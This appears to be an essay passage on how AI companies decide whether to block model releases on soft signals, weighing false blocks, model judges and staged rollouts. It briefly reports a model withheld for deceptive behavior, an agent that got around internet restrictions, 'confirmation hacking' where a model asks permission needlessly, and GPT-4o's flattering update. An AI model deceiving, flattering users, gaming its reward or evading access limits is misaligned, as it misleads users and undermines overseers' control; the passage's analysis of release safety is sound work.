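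Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI will look for the root cause, use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, and apply reinforcement learning that rewards the right behavior. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* noted at the time that training of OpenAI's most advanced models was still paused after a separate incident in which an agent got around internet restrictions.

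If the fix is to reward the model in training for asking permission, the model may start asking when it doesn't need to. OpenAI already tracks that fault as "confirmation hacking", so the next candidate should at least be tested for it.

### The cost of blocking a release on soft signals

OpenAI could withhold GPT-6.1 Astra based on test results. It is harder to decide what to do when the results look good but a few experienced people feel that something is off, as some of OpenAI's testers did before the GPT-4o update of April 2025. That case is well known because the testers turned out to be right. Updates that make some testers uneasy and then cause no trouble rarely get written about, so the GPT-4o case doesn't show that a company should always listen to such testers.

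Suppose that 10 out of 100 updates have a serious fault, and that testers feel uneasy about 8 of those and 18 of the 90 good ones. If the company blocked all 26, more than two thirds of its blocks would be mistakes, even though the testers had been uneasy about most of the faulty updates. These rates are invented, and no company has published real ones. A company could collect them by having testers write down their doubts before each release and checking later which ones were justified.

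Blocking an update by mistake is harmful because an update usually contains improvements too. Users are left with faults that the new version fixes, and delaying a security repair can be more dangerous than releasing a chatbot with an odd tone. Delay also costs the company money and gives its competitors time, so managers will be under pressure to dismiss a concern that nobody can measure.

People may also disagree about whether a change is for the worse, as they did over GPT-5's tone. Using a model as the judge doesn't resolve the disagreement, because its ratings reflect a standard that people may also dispute. Sheahan and Carroll warn that their judge, an OpenAI model, might favor other OpenAI models, although replacing it with an older OpenAI model hardly changed the ranking. A written standard such as the Model Spec settles some of these disputes in advance, but it can't cover behavior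 that nobody has anticipated.

A soft signal is most useful as a reason to investigate before deciding. If several testers think a model sounds wrong, the company can ask each of them for examples, turn these into a claim, and check it on a few thousand replayed conversations. That might take days rather than months, and the company would then know what the fault is and how often it occurs. In the invented example above, if the investigation cleared 16 of the 18 good updates and none of the 8 bad ones, the company would block 10 updates and be right about 8 of them.

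If doubt remains, a company can release the update to fewer people first, as Anthropic plans to do with some changes to Claude Code. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI proposed an "alpha" phase in which volunteers try some models early and give feedback. Volunteers are probably more enthusiastic and experienced than the average user, so they may not notice what would upset other people. Any trial on real users also exposes some of them to the update's faults, which is easier to justify when the fault is a strange metaphor than when it is an agent exceeding its permissions.
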